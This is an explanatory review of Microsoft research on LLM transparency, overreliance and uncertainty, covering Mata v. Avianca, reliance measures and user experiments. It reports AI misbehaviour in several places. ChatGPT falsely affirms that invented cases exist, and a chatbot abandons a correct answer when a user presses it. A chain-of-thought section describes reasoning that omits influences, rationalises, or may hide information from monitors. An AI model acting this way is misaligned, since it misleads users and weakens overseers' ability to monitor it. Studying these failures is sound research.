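# Microsoft research on transparency, uncertainty and overreliance with large language models

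## The problem, the researchers and the basic terms

Between 2022 and 2025, a group of Microsoft researchers studied how people decide whether to accept an AI system's output, and how designers can help them decide well. Most of this work concerns large language models (LLMs). Developers train these models on very large amounts of text, and the models produce text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of a word. ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot and many search engines and coding assistants run on LLMs. The three main works are a 2022 review of research on overreliance (accepting wrong outputs), a 2023 research agenda on transparency (what people need to understand about a system to use it properly), and a 2024 experiment on how users react when an answer opens with words like "I'm not sure, but".

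The difficulty behind all three is that an LLM's text is usually grammatical, confident and on topic whether or not it is true. Readers can take a person's clumsy writing as a hint to be careful, but an LLM's errors seldom come with such a hint. In *Fostering appropriate reliance on AI*, a short talk for Microsoft's Research Forum, Vorvoreanu (2024) named this as one reason generative AI has made an old problem worse. Checking an answer also takes effort, and longer answers take more. According to Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu (2024), in *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, users often skip checking and treat an answer's fluency, length and speed as signs of its accuracy.

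A lawsuit in New York made the problem widely known in 2023. Roberto Mata had sued the airline Avianca, alleging that a serving cart struck his knee during a flight, and his lawyers filed a brief that cited court opinions invented by ChatGPT. Neither Avianca's lawyers nor the court could find some of the cases, so the court ordered Mata's lawyers to produce copies. According to the Wikipedia article *Mata v. Avianca, Inc*, they submitted purported texts of all but one, after ChatGPT had returned the answer that the cases "indeed exist" and were available in standard legal databases. On 22 June Judge P. Kevin Castel ordered two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000 for submitting the fake cases and then standing by them, as the ABA Journal reported in *Lawyers who 'doubled down' and defended ChatGPT's fake cases must pay $5K*. They also had to write to every judge falsely named as an author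 of the six fake opinions.

In his sanctions order in *Mata v. Avianca*, Castel wrote that there is nothing inherently improper about using a reliable AI tool for assistance, but that existing rules make attorneys the gatekeepers for the accuracy of what they file. A search in one of those databases would have exposed the fakes in minutes. The lawyers instead checked by asking ChatGPT again, but a chatbot's answer to a second question is weak evidence of whether its first answer was right. Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu illustrate the opposite failure with a user who gets the right location for the Taj Mahal, asks "Are you sure?", and receives an apology and a new answer, Australia.

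*I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), which reports the experiment, cites the lawyer's brief on its first page as an example of the harm overreliance can do. *Advancing transparency*, Microsoft's survey of its own research, mentions the same episode as a sign of how easily people misunderstand what these models can do.

### Reliance and trust

Reliance means accepting a system's output or acting on it. Trust is an attitude towards the system, which researchers usually measure with a questionnaire. The two often go together, but not always. A lawyer who distrusts chatbots may still paste in a citation from one without checking it because a brief is due in a few hours. Another lawyer may trust the chatbot and still look up every case out of professional habit.

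Kim and colleagues point out that trust and reliance each have many definitions, and that experimenters commonly treat a participant's agreement with the AI's answer as a measure of both. They therefore recorded behaviour, such as whether a participant's final answer matched the system's and whether the participant clicked on the sources it listed, and separately asked participants to rate the system. The ratings divided trust into beliefs (whether the system is able, benevolent and honest) and intentions (whether the participant would want to use it). Measuring behaviour and trust separately is useful because a design change may alter how people feel about a product without altering what they do with its answers, or the reverse.

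When reliance is treated as behaviour, overreliance means accepting a wrong AI output and underreliance means rejecting a correct one. Appropriate reliance means accepting correct outputs and rejecting wrong ones.

Mata's lawyers over-relied on a chatbot. A colleague who read about their case and then rejected a genuine, helpful precedent because a chatbot had found it would be under-relying, and the client would be worse off. Under-reliance tends to attract less attention, perhaps because judges don't sanction lawyers for it. A warning that merely frightens people off doesn't solve the problem, because someone who refuses every output avoids over-reliance but loses everything the system gets right. The researchers want people to distinguish good outputs from bad ones, which is much harder to achieve than making them cautious.

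Some researchers define overreliance more broadly. In her talk, Vorvoreanu included accepting incomplete outputs as well as incorrect ones. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI* (2025) also includes inappropriately delegating decisions to an LLM. That definition would cover someone who lets a chatbot decide whether they should leave a job, even though there is no correct answer to compare with the output. Kim and colleagues used the narrower definition and yes-or-no questions with known answers, because they wanted to measure agreement and correctness.

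### The researchers and the three works

The researchers came from two parts of Microsoft. FATE is a group within Microsoft Research that studies fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics in AI. Its web page describes work that draws on fields such as human-computer interaction, sociology, anthropology and law, and the group publishes mainly as academics do. Aether is the company's internal research and advisory body on AI ethics and effects in engineering and research, and its work is closer to the products. In 2024, for example, Vorvoreanu was leading a team of researchers and product builders from across the company who worked on appropriate reliance on generative AI, particularly Copilot. The two bodies overlap, and an earlier staff page lists Jennifer Wortman Vaughan as both a member of FATE and co-chair of Aether's working group on transparency.

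Aether's review, *Overreliance on AI* (Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2022), came first. It draws on about 60 papers from several research areas to explain what overreliance is, how it happens and how designers can reduce it. Much of the research available concerned older kinds of AI, such as decision-support and recommender systems, which typically give a doctor or a shopper a single recommendation to accept or reject. Passi and Vorvoreanu were concerned about overreliance partly because policymakers and practitioners were calling for human oversight of AI. Such oversight makes users the last safeguard against AI failures, and users who accept wrong outputs provide little protection.

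Q. Vera Liao and Vaughan, both then in FATE, contributed equally to the research agenda *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs* (Liao and Vaughan, 2023), which they finished in August 2023 and the *Harvard Data Science Review* published in 2024. They asked what the people who build, use or are affected by LLMs need to understand about them, and how far existing methods could provide that understanding. One method they discussed was communicating uncertainty. They noted that a chatbot, unlike most earlier systems, can hedge in ordinary words instead of displaying a score. They added that developers may find such hedging harder to control and interpret, and that nobody yet had good principles for doing it.

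The 2024 experiment addressed that gap by testing whether an LLM's expressions of uncertainty change what users believe and do, and whether the exact wording matters. Sunnie S. Y. Kim, Liao, Vorvoreanu, Stephanie Ballard and Vaughan presented it in Rio de Janeiro in June 2024 at FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. They include members of both earlier projects, and Samir Passi is named in the acknowledgements. They cited the agenda among the calls for LLMs to communicate uncertainty, and the review for its warning that remedies against overreliance can fail or even increase it. Kim was a doctoral student at Princeton and did most of her work on the study as an intern at Microsoft. According to her Siebel Scholars profile, she interned with the FATE group.

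Aether followed with two more reports on overreliance. Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu (2024) synthesized about 50 papers, this time on generative AI, and already cited the experiment. Passi, Dhanorkar and colleagues (2025), in *Overreliance risk identification and mitigation framework*, turned the research into questions and design goals for product teams.

Vaughan is still at Microsoft Research in New York City, where she is a Senior Principal Research Manager in the FATE group, according to her Microsoft page. Liao, listed on an older Microsoft page as working at the company's Montreal laboratory, is now an associate professor at the University of Michigan. After her doctorate and a period at Apple, Kim returned to Microsoft as a senior researcher in FATE, according to her Microsoft page. In May 2026, Vorvoreanu was a principal applied scientist at Microsoft and also taught at the University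 of Washington, according to *Mihaela Vorvoreanu and Her Fight for Good AI* (2026), published by the university's Global Innovation Exchange.

Kim and colleagues write that being employees of a technology company influenced both their research questions and the design of their study. They had observed and joined discussions about how to develop and deploy LLM products responsibly, which shaped their sense of which gaps in knowledge mattered. They also had the money for large experiments, which some teams lack. They think their time in industry probably influenced their view that responsibly deployed LLM applications may bring benefits, although they acknowledge fundamental limitations in using LLMs to find information. They encourage research teams in academia and civil society to study overreliance too.

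The researchers' connection to Microsoft matters. The answers that participants saw in the experiment came, with small changes, from Copilot in Bing, a Microsoft product. The researchers also sometimes adopt the company's point of view without remarking on it. Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu list "product abandonment" among the negative consequences of inappropriate reliance, next to poor performance and ineffective human oversight. Abandonment is plainly negative for a company that sells the product, but a researcher with no stake in it might reply that abandoning a tool that keeps misleading you is sometimes the right response. None of this makes the findings wrong, but it helps explain why the researchers mostly study how people can use LLMs well and spend less time on whether a given task should involve one at all.

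### Models, adapted models and applications

An AI application usually has several layers, and different parties may be responsible for them. Saying that "the AI" gave a wrong answer is therefore too vague for questions about transparency and reliance. Liao and Vaughan distinguish three layers: the pre-trained model, the adapted model and the application.

The pre-trained model is the product of the first, very expensive round of training. It works with tokens, which are characters, words or other short strings. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to each token that might come next:

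P(next token | preceding text)

To write, the system picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step. Depending on how it picks, the same prompt can lead to different answers. The procedure itself doesn't check whether a court case exists, but the system is good at producing a plausible case name, docket number and quotation.

An adapted model is a pre-trained model whose behaviour has been changed for a purpose. In fine-tuning, developers update the model's internal parameters with additional, more specialised data. A popular form is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's preferences between outputs serve as the reward signal. Prompting changes the behaviour through instructions or examples in the input text, without updating the parameters. A model may be adapted several times. For example, its creators may fine-tune it on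 human preferences, another firm may fine-tune it on medical or legal documents, and a user, probably without thinking of it as adaptation, may then type in a few examples of the desired output.

An LLM-infused application is the product that people use, such as a chatbot, a search engine or a writing assistant. It may contain more than one model, filters on inputs and outputs, connections to outside services, or a conventional search engine whose results it bases its answers on. Changing any of these parts can change how the application behaves.

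So evidence about one layer does not automatically apply to the next. For example, the same model could sit behind a chatbot that answers from the model alone and a search tool that first retrieves documents and links to them. The two might make different mistakes, and they give users different ways to catch those mistakes. The firm that builds an application often did not build the model, and may have access to it only through an interface that accepts and returns text. It may therefore know too little about the training data to tell its customers much about it.

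Liao and Vaughan observe that a person may also place trust in different layers: the underlying model, the application, the company behind the application (because of its brand, for example) or one particular function. Someone who correctly believes that an LLM is powerful may still be wrong to conclude that a particular chatbot is safe to use for looking up case law.

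## What transparency means for large language models

Liao and Vaughan consider a system transparent to the extent that the people concerned can form an appropriate understanding of what it can do, how it works, and how to use or control its outputs. Publishing information is only a means to that understanding. For example, a company could release every parameter of a model and still leave a lawyer unable to tell whether a chatbot built on it is good at finding precedents.

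They distinguish functional understanding, knowing what a system can do and how to use it, from mechanistic understanding, knowing how and why it works. A person can have either without the other. A lawyer who has learned that a certain chatbot makes up citations has useful functional understanding, even if she doesn't know what a token is. An engineer who can explain how the model picks each token may not know how often it gets aviation law wrong.

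Both kinds of understanding belong to what researchers call a mental model, a person's picture of what a system can do and how it works. Mental models are often incomplete and unstable, and they tend towards simple rules. The lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca*, who asked ChatGPT whether its cases were real, seem to have thought it could look them up. People find it hard to change a mental model once they have formed it, even when they know of evidence against it. Liao and Vaughan therefore consider marketing and media coverage important too, since both shape the public's picture of LLMs.

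### Why the recipient's goal matters

Their case for judging transparency by its effects on people has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People seek information about a system in order to do something, such as learn, make a decision or find a fault.
2. Their goals differ. A developer may want to improve a model, a user to act on an output, a regulator to check that a firm obeys the law, and a person affected by a decision to contest it.
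3. Information can raise people's trust in a system without giving them good reason to trust it.
4. So the test of a transparency measure is whether it helps its recipient reach their goal.

Some uses, such as generating a poem for fun, therefore need very little transparency, and designers must say whose goal they are serving before they can evaluate transparency.

Liao and Vaughan want people to trust a system only as much as it deserves, whereas a common idea in the technology industry is that transparency is a way to build trust. They cite earlier work in which data scientists used two common interpretability techniques to look for problems in datasets and models. There was evidence that the techniques made the data scientists overconfident about the model.

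The goal-based test works less well when nobody knows the goal in advance. A researcher reading a list of training sources may find something no one had thought to look for. If firms had to disclose only what served a recognised purpose, they could withhold the list. For public disclosure, at least, it seems wise to publish some things before anyone knows exactly who will use them.

### An experiment with apartment prices

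*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether seeing inside a model helps people use it, in four experiments with 3,800 participants in total. The model was a linear regression, which multiplies each feature of an apartment by a fixed number and adds up the results.

In the first experiment, 1,250 people estimated the selling prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side. The researchers randomly assigned most of them a version of the model to help. The model used either two features (bathrooms and square footage) or eight, and it either showed its arithmetic or gave only its prediction. These participants all saw the same apartments and predictions, so any difference in their behaviour had to come from how the model was presented.

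People who saw the arithmetic of the two-feature model were better at guessing what it would predict. But on ordinary apartments, they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box, even though following the model would have made their estimates more accurate. The last apartment was invented, with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its prediction was too high. People who could see that figure corrected the error less than people who couldn't.

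The most likely reason is information overload. In the fourth experiment, a note saying that the apartment was unusual nearly eliminated the difference. In the third, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and those who then saw its arithmetic corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments.

The harm did not appear in every case. For a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, the first experiment found no significant difference in how far people departed from the model's prediction. The participants were also online workers, and estate agents might have noticed the extra bathrooms. Still, the same display helped people predict the model's output and made it harder for them to catch its worst mistake, so whether it is helpful depends on the goal.

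### One search engine, three people

Suppose a firm builds a search engine that retrieves web pages and uses an LLM to write an answer from them. The developer choosing the model wants to know how well each candidate summarises documents and where it tends to fail. Published evaluations of the pre-trained model can give her ideas, but she also has to test the version she adapts.

A user who asks the search engine about a drug dose wants to know whether that particular answer is right. He can't tell from a high average score, but he might be able to tell by opening the linked sources and checking whether they support the answer. Liao and Vaughan cite a study which found that generative search engines often produced unsupported statements and inaccurate citations.

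Suppose the search engine describes an accountant as a convicted fraudster, when in fact she was a witness at the trial. She may never have used the search engine, but she needs to find out that it is spreading the claim, whether the error came from a web page or from the model, and who can correct it. Even full answers are of little use to her if the firm offers no way to contest the claim. Liao and Vaughan therefore pair transparency with control, so that people can act on what they learn.

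### Why LLMs make transparency harder

Liao and Vaughan name seven features of LLMs and their use that make transparency difficult. Two of them limit what even the developers know. Nobody can list everything an LLM might do, and its architecture is so large that access to its internals does not by itself explain its behaviour.

Two more features keep knowledge inside the company. The technology is often proprietary, and organisations feel pressure to move fast and deploy at scale.

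The other three affect the people who receive the information. Applications are new and complex, and the audience is far more diverse than it was for earlier AI systems. Public perceptions also change quickly and are often wrong, so an explanation may have to correct false beliefs before adding new information.

These difficulties call for different remedies, because a law requiring a firm to publish what it knows doesn't help when the firm itself lacks the knowledge.

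### Model reports and published evaluations

Liao and Vaughan examine four existing approaches to transparency: model reporting, published evaluations, explanations, and communicating uncertainty. The 2024 experiment later tested the last of these.

The best-known form of model reporting is the model card, a standard document that describes a model's inputs and outputs, training data, algorithm, intended uses and test results. It helps developers judge whether a model suits their purpose. Good cards also break down results by group or condition, because a model that does well on average may do badly for some people.

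A card is easier to write for a system that detects spam than for one that will attempt almost anything a user asks. LLM providers often describe a few intended uses and show sample prompts and responses, but well-chosen samples can make a model look better than it is. People struggle to write good documentation even for simpler material. In a study by Vaughan and others, practitioners documenting a dataset were unsure how much detail to give and whom they were writing for, and some were unsure what counted as a dataset.

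It is still unclear what different readers need from such a report, especially readers who are adapting the model themselves. Liao and Vaughan suggest interactive reports that let people try the model on their own data. This would help the developer of the search engine, although a few successful trials could also give her false confidence.

Published evaluations provide evidence of how well a system performs. They can be straightforward for a system with one narrow task, but with LLMs it is hard to decide even what to test. BIG-bench, built by more than 400 researchers, contains over 200 language tasks, so many readers find its results hard to interpret. Other evaluators gave models human tests such as the bar exam, but a good score may not mean the same thing for a model as for a person. Liao and Vaughan think evaluators too rarely ask who an evaluation is for.

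A high score also means less if the test questions were in the training data, which outsiders can rarely check. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 indicators of openness and found that none adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests.

### Explanations

Explanations aim to show how a model produces its outputs. Some older models, such as short lists of rules, were simple enough to read directly. For more complex models, researchers developed methods that approximate the reasons for an output after the fact, for example by scoring how much each part of the input mattered. Many of these methods are impractical for LLMs, because the models are too large or because outsiders don't have access to their internals and training data.

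Users can more easily ask the LLM why it gave its answer, but the reply is also generated text. Liao and Vaughan hold that a good explanation must at least be understandable to its recipient, useful for the recipient's goal, and reasonably faithful to how the model works. An LLM's explanation of its own answer is usually easy to understand, but it isn't guaranteed to be faithful.

They illustrate this with an example from Bubeck and colleagues' 2023 tests of an early GPT-4. The model translated "The doctor is here" into Portuguese with a masculine noun and explained that the masculine is usually the default. Asked which professions have a feminine default, it listed teacher among them. In a new session, it translated "The teacher is here" with a masculine noun and again explained that the masculine is the default. The answers from the two sessions contradict each other, but each sounds reasonable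 alone, so a user who saw only one session would have no reason to be suspicious.

### Whether written reasoning is faithful

Many newer models write out a chain of thought, a series of reasoning steps, before they answer. It looks like a record of how the model reached its conclusion. To check whether it is, researchers often ask a question twice, the second time with a hint pointing to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer and its reasoning never mentions the hint, the reasoning has left out something that affected the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reports that Turpin and colleagues found such omissions in 2023, as did Chen and colleagues in 2025.

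A later paper, *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025), found that models trained to reason at length mentioned the cues that influenced them significantly more often than other models did. Those cues were planted hints, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) documents unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions too. For example, a model might answer yes to both "Is X greater than Y?" and "Is Y greater than X?", with a plausible argument each time. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes chains of thought that mislead by omission, giving no false reason but leaving out important parts of the decision.

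Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, took a different approach and measured how much an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do next. In one of their tasks, a model judges whether a patient has heart disease and explains why. A second model then predicts its judgement of a similar patient, once with the explanation and once without. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

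(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the observer is right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the score is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30%. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, scores ranged from 11% to 37%. The models' own explanations helped the observer more than those written by other models, even stronger ones, which suggests that a model has some information about itself that an outsider lacks.

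Between 5% and 15% of explanations, however, led all five observer models to the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women, citing a principle of not intervening when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the genders, it swerved into the men. GPT-4 did something similar in its translations, giving a general rule and then dropping it when the case changed. When models predicted people's incomes, misleading explanations were more common when education or occupation changed than when sex or race did, so these results don't show that models mostly hide social bias.

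These results are good evidence that written explanations carry information. They are weaker evidence that the explanations help people, because all the observers were LLMs and every task had two possible answers. The drug-dose user from the earlier example has one answer and needs to know whether it is true. An explanation could show exactly how the model decides without showing whether that answer is true.

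Faithfulness also depends on training. According to *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026), training models to reason more briefly mostly made their reasoning less useful for predicting their answers to related questions, although their reasoning mentioned biasing influences about as often as before.

No single test catches every kind of unfaithfulness. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe three kinds. A model may invent a justification for an answer it has already settled on. It may need the extra computation that writing out its reasoning provides, while the words reflect little of that computation. Or it may hide information in its choice of words. Davies and Bearman therefore want developers to publish results from a set of tests, and found that no leading developer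 does. Anthropic and OpenAI report some tests but run them differently, and Google DeepMind does not report them systematically. OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, suggested that the model's reasoning was less faithful in some scenarios than an earlier model's.

### Objections, and how much developers disclose

Some scholars doubt that transparency achieves much. Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford use the phrase "seeing without knowing" for disclosure that people can look at but not understand or act on, and which may give them a false sense of power. Liao and Vaughan accept the criticism, and their definition answers part of it, since information that nobody understands doesn't count as transparency. The definition doesn't help the accountant, however, because she could understand perfectly how the search engine came to slander her and still have no way to stop it.

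Critics also warn that disclosure can shift responsibility to users, because a firm that has published its model's weaknesses can blame anyone who ignored them. Liao and Vaughan reply that information should be easier to absorb and that society needs other ways to hold firms accountable, including regulation and outside audits. Their second point is stronger, because clearer warnings help users but also make them easier to blame. Blaming lawyers may be fair, since they have a professional duty to check what they file, but it makes no sense to blame the accountant, who never saw a warning.

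Commercial secrecy is harder to address, because a research agenda can't make companies disclose information. Wan and colleagues found that the average openness score rose from 37 out of 100 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. The 2025 score isn't directly comparable, because they had changed the indicators and added companies. But some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 and stopped in 2025. IBM scored 95, which suggests that much of the secrecy is a choice, although IBM may have more to gain from openness because it sells mainly to other businesses.

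*AI leaders say they want to be transparent* (Ritchie, December 2026) urges companies to publish the computing power used to train each model, a figure they already have. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently promised to be "extremely transparent". The figure would help people who track the pace of AI development, but not the drug-dose user. *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (Allison-Hope and Wallace, 2026) argues that companies should decide who a disclosure is for and what decisions it should inform. Wallace works for Partnership on AI, which publishes recommendations on disclosure and is one of Allison-Hope's clients.

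Davies and Bearman recommend that developers show a model's raw reasoning to qualified outsiders, such as accredited researchers and government evaluators, rather than to everyone. If it were public, competitors could use it to train their own models, and it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. Several developers have already shared such reasoning with METR, a non-profit evaluator, under agreed terms. This access lets outsiders check a company's claims but gives them no say in what the company does next. For example, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models. The disclosure drew criticism, but OpenAI still released the model.

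## What overreliance is, how it is measured and what reduces it

People can know that a system makes mistakes and still accept a wrong answer from it. In their 2022 review, Passi and Vorvoreanu wrote that people overrely because they overestimate the system's performance or underestimate their own. The resulting errors can eventually make people lose trust in the system, and they may then rely on it too little.

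Liao, in *Facilitating Appropriate Reliance on AI*, a set of lecture slides, presents a simple model of the same choice:

Expected value of relying = Pm × R − (1 − Pm) × L

Expected value of not relying = Ph × R − (1 − Ph) × L

Pm is the user's estimate of the probability that the model is right, Ph is her estimate of the probability that her own answer is right, R is the reward for being right and L is the loss from being wrong. Subtracting the second line from the first gives (Pm − Ph) × (R + L), so a user who follows this rule relies on the model whenever she thinks it is more likely to be right than she is. She can choose badly if she misjudges either probability. Knowing little about AI tends to increase reliance, and time pressure can affect how much people revise their estimates when they see new information.

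The model leaves out the option of checking. If a check costs c and always reveals the right answer, checking is better than relying on the system when (1 − Pm) × (R + L) is greater than c. If Mata's lawyers had thought a citation was 95% likely to be real, and had counted only the $5,000 penalty as a loss and nothing as a reward, skipping the check would have had an expected cost of $250. That is more than the cost of a few minutes in a legal database. People who skip such checks may overestimate the system or find checking too tedious, and these causes need different remedies.

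The form of overreliance also depends on the task. In their 2024 synthesis, Passi and colleagues describe college students who accepted several incorrect suggestions from GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, without reviewing them properly. They also describe people who wrote advertisements with an LLM and stayed so close to its first draft that their advertisements became less diverse. The narrow definition of overreliance would not cover the second group, because the drafts need not have contained errors.

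### Measuring reliance

Suppose a chatbot answers eight yes-or-no questions, four of them correctly. A user accepts all four right answers and three of the wrong ones. The four possible combinations of output and response then look like this:

| | User accepts | User rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Output is right** | Correct reliance on the AI: 4 | Underreliance: 0 |
| **Output is wrong** | Overreliance: 3 | Correct self-reliance: 1 |

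Passi and colleagues recommend two measures from earlier work by Schemmer and others. The first is the share of correct outputs that the user accepts, here 4 out of 4, or 100%. The second is the share of wrong outputs that the user rejects, here 1 out of 4, or 25%. Rejecting a wrong "yes" leaves the correct "no", so the user gets five of the eight answers right, an accuracy of 62.5%.

Accuracy alone can hide overreliance. If the same user behaved the same way with a chatbot that was right 90% of the time, her accuracy would be 0.9 × 100% + 0.1 × 25%, or 92.5%. She would look far more competent but would still catch only 25% of the chatbot's errors.

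Agreement is also an imperfect sign of reliance, because a user may agree with an answer that she would have given anyway. Some experimenters therefore ask participants for their own answer before showing them the AI's, and count how often those who disagreed switch to the AI's answer. Passi and colleagues also suggest the more practical test of whether the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. The user in the example scores higher than the chatbot's 50%, but if she would have scored 70% without it, the chatbot has lowered her score.

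### Judging the outcome or the strategy

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) objects to judging reliance by whether the AI's output turned out to be right. Its example is a person who is right 60% of the time and an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. If she is unsure of an answer and follows the AI in a rare case where it is wrong, the usual definition counts this as overreliance. Yet in 100,000 such decisions, she would make about one error by always following the AI and about 40,000 by always following her own judgement.

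They call the usual approach outcome-graded and propose a strategy-graded one, in which reliance is appropriate if a person accepts the AI's recommendation when she can expect it to do better than she would, and rejects it otherwise. They point out that two loan applications can be identical in every recorded detail and receive the same prediction, yet one borrower repays and the other defaults. Under the outcome-graded approach, a bank officer who accepted both predictions relied appropriately in one case and inappropriately in the other, although she had no way to tell them apart.

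This seems right as a standard for blaming people, but it is harder to apply. The user needs a good estimate of how accurate the AI is on cases like hers, and an overall average may not be enough. Fok and Weld give the example of experienced photographers, who trust a camera's automatic exposure except in snow. A user who relies only on past averages will always defer to whichever has the better record, herself or the AI, so the two together can never do better than that one alone. The strategic view also doesn't excuse Mata's lawyers. Even if ChatGPT had known more case law than they did, they could easily have checked its citations.

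Good reliance doesn't guarantee good results either. In another of Fok and Weld's examples, Avery is right 80% of the time alone and Blake 50%. Both use an AI that is right only 10% of the time, but they can always tell when it is right. They rely on it equally well, yet Avery's accuracy rises only to 82% and Blake's to 55%. Fok and Weld would prefer that researchers measure overall performance.

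Partly correct outputs are a problem for both approaches. Passi and colleagues recommend the strategy-graded approach for generative AI partly because its outputs are often neither fully right nor fully wrong. But you can know that a chatbot drafts better briefs than you do without knowing which of its ten citations is fake. Researchers could score each citation separately, but they would then miss a crucial precedent the chatbot left out.

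Liao adds that users of LLMs may adopt part of an output, edit it or just take an idea from it, so reliance is no longer a yes-or-no choice. People can also disagree about what makes an output good. A job applicant may want a persuasive cover letter, while the employer wants a truthful one and rival applicants want a fair contest. Measures of agreement work best for questions with known correct answers, and most of the evidence on remedies comes from such questions.

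### Explanations that help people check

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it helps a person verify the answer. If an AI says that a maze has a way out, a person has to solve the maze to check. If the AI also draws the path, she can check it in seconds. (A path that runs through a wall doesn't prove that there is no way out, however.) By contrast, highlighting the words that led an AI to call a film review positive doesn't show that the review is positive.

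Fok and Weld listed 29 results from earlier studies, including the apartment-price experiments. In all five where the explanation let people check the AI's answer, people and AI together did better than either alone. This happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three, people and AI together also did better than either alone when people saw only the AI's recommendation and confidence, without an explanation. The pattern is striking, but five is a small number, and they decided for themselves which explanations allowed checking.

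Giving people missing background facts is one way to make checking easier. Goyal, Briakou and colleagues (2023), in *What Else Do I Need to Know?*, showed participants answers from a small language model with the passage each answer came from. One question was which non-Swedish actress starred in a certain film, and the model's answer was Alicia Vikander. The passage didn't mention that Vikander is Swedish, so a participant who didn't know this could not catch the error. Participants agreed with 61% of wrong answers without such facts and 47% with them. Agreement with right answers stayed at about 88%.

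But the background also seemed to make people surer of their mistakes. Average confidence in wrong judgements rose from 3.55 to 3.89 on a five-point scale, though this evidence was weaker (p = 0.03, against the study's threshold of 0.01). Highlighting the important sentences didn't help. The researchers took the background from a prepared dataset, whereas a real product would have to find the right facts itself.

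In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT argue both for and against claims. They asked 80 online workers, 16 in each of five groups, to judge 20 difficult claims each. When ChatGPT's ordinary, one-sided explanation was wrong, people who read it were right 35% of the time, compared with 49% for people who had no help. People who saw both arguments were right 56% of the time on these claims. But on claims where the one-sided explanation was right, adding the second argument reduced accuracy from 87% to 73%.

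By these figures, showing both sides raises accuracy by 21 percentage points when the ordinary explanation is wrong and lowers it by 14 when it is right. It improves overall accuracy only if the ordinary explanation is wrong more than 40% of the time, and ChatGPT's explanations were wrong 22% of the time. Showing both sides can backfire because an LLM can argue well for a false claim. When asked to defend a false claim about the baseball manager Joe Torre, ChatGPT ranked him third in all-time wins instead of fifth, and some participants believed it.

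When the one-sided explanation was wrong, plain Wikipedia passages did about as well as the two-sided arguments (54%). Overall, people who read passages were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for people who read one-sided explanations. Reading the passages took 2.53 minutes per claim, compared with 1.01 for the explanations. A busy user might reasonably prefer the explanation for a trivial question, but not for a question about a drug dose.

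### Self-critiques and prompts to reflect

An LLM can also criticise its own output. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI trained models to point out flaws in summaries, for example that a summary set a story in a medieval kingdom without mentioning that the kingdom was in a video game. People asked to look for flaws found about 50% more when they saw these critiques, but this doesn't show that ordinary users would make better decisions about which summaries to accept. The method also makes the model critique even perfect answers, and users will see those critiques unless something else filters them out. Passi and colleagues warn that seeing more flaws can lower people's opinion of a system and lead to underreliance.

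Other designs interrupt users with a pause or a question to make them think. If a chatbot says that technology stocks give the highest returns, the user might also see a question about when they would not. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, found that such interruptions reduced overreliance significantly more than simple explanations did. But people tended to like and trust a design less the better they performed with it, and the interruptions mostly helped people who already enjoy effortful thinking. The users who most need the help may therefore benefit least and switch it off.

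To get people to think, a system can make them commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) compared this procedure with showing the AI's suggestion at once and found no evidence that it reduces overreliance. The next section covers expressions of uncertainty, another possible remedy.

### An experiment with explanations and sources

Most chatbots explain their answers, and many link to sources. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested how these features affect reliance. Their co-authors included Liao and two Princeton researchers, Tania Lombrozo and Olga Russakovsky. The team presented the work at CHI, a large human-computer interaction conference.

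The researchers first watched 16 people answer three questions each with ChatGPT while thinking aloud. ChatGPT's first response was wrong in 13 cases, and in nine of them the participant still submitted the wrong answer. The participants then tried the questions again with suggested follow-up prompts, such as asking ChatGPT why it might be wrong. In 44 of 47 cases they gave the same answer as before, but their confidence rose more than twice as often as it fell. The participants' comments suggested that explanations, sources, and contradictions within or between answers affected how much they relied on ChatGPT.

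The main experiment, in August 2024, had 308 participants in the United States. Each answered eight difficult yes-or-no or either-or questions with help from "Theta", a fictional AI whose responses the researchers had prepared with ChatGPT and the search engine Perplexity. Theta was right on four questions and wrong on four. In each set of four, one response gave only an answer, one added an explanation, one added links to three sources, and one added both an explanation and links. Participants could open the links but not search the web. The researchers assigned the formats to questions at random and registered their analysis plan in advance.

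| What came with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

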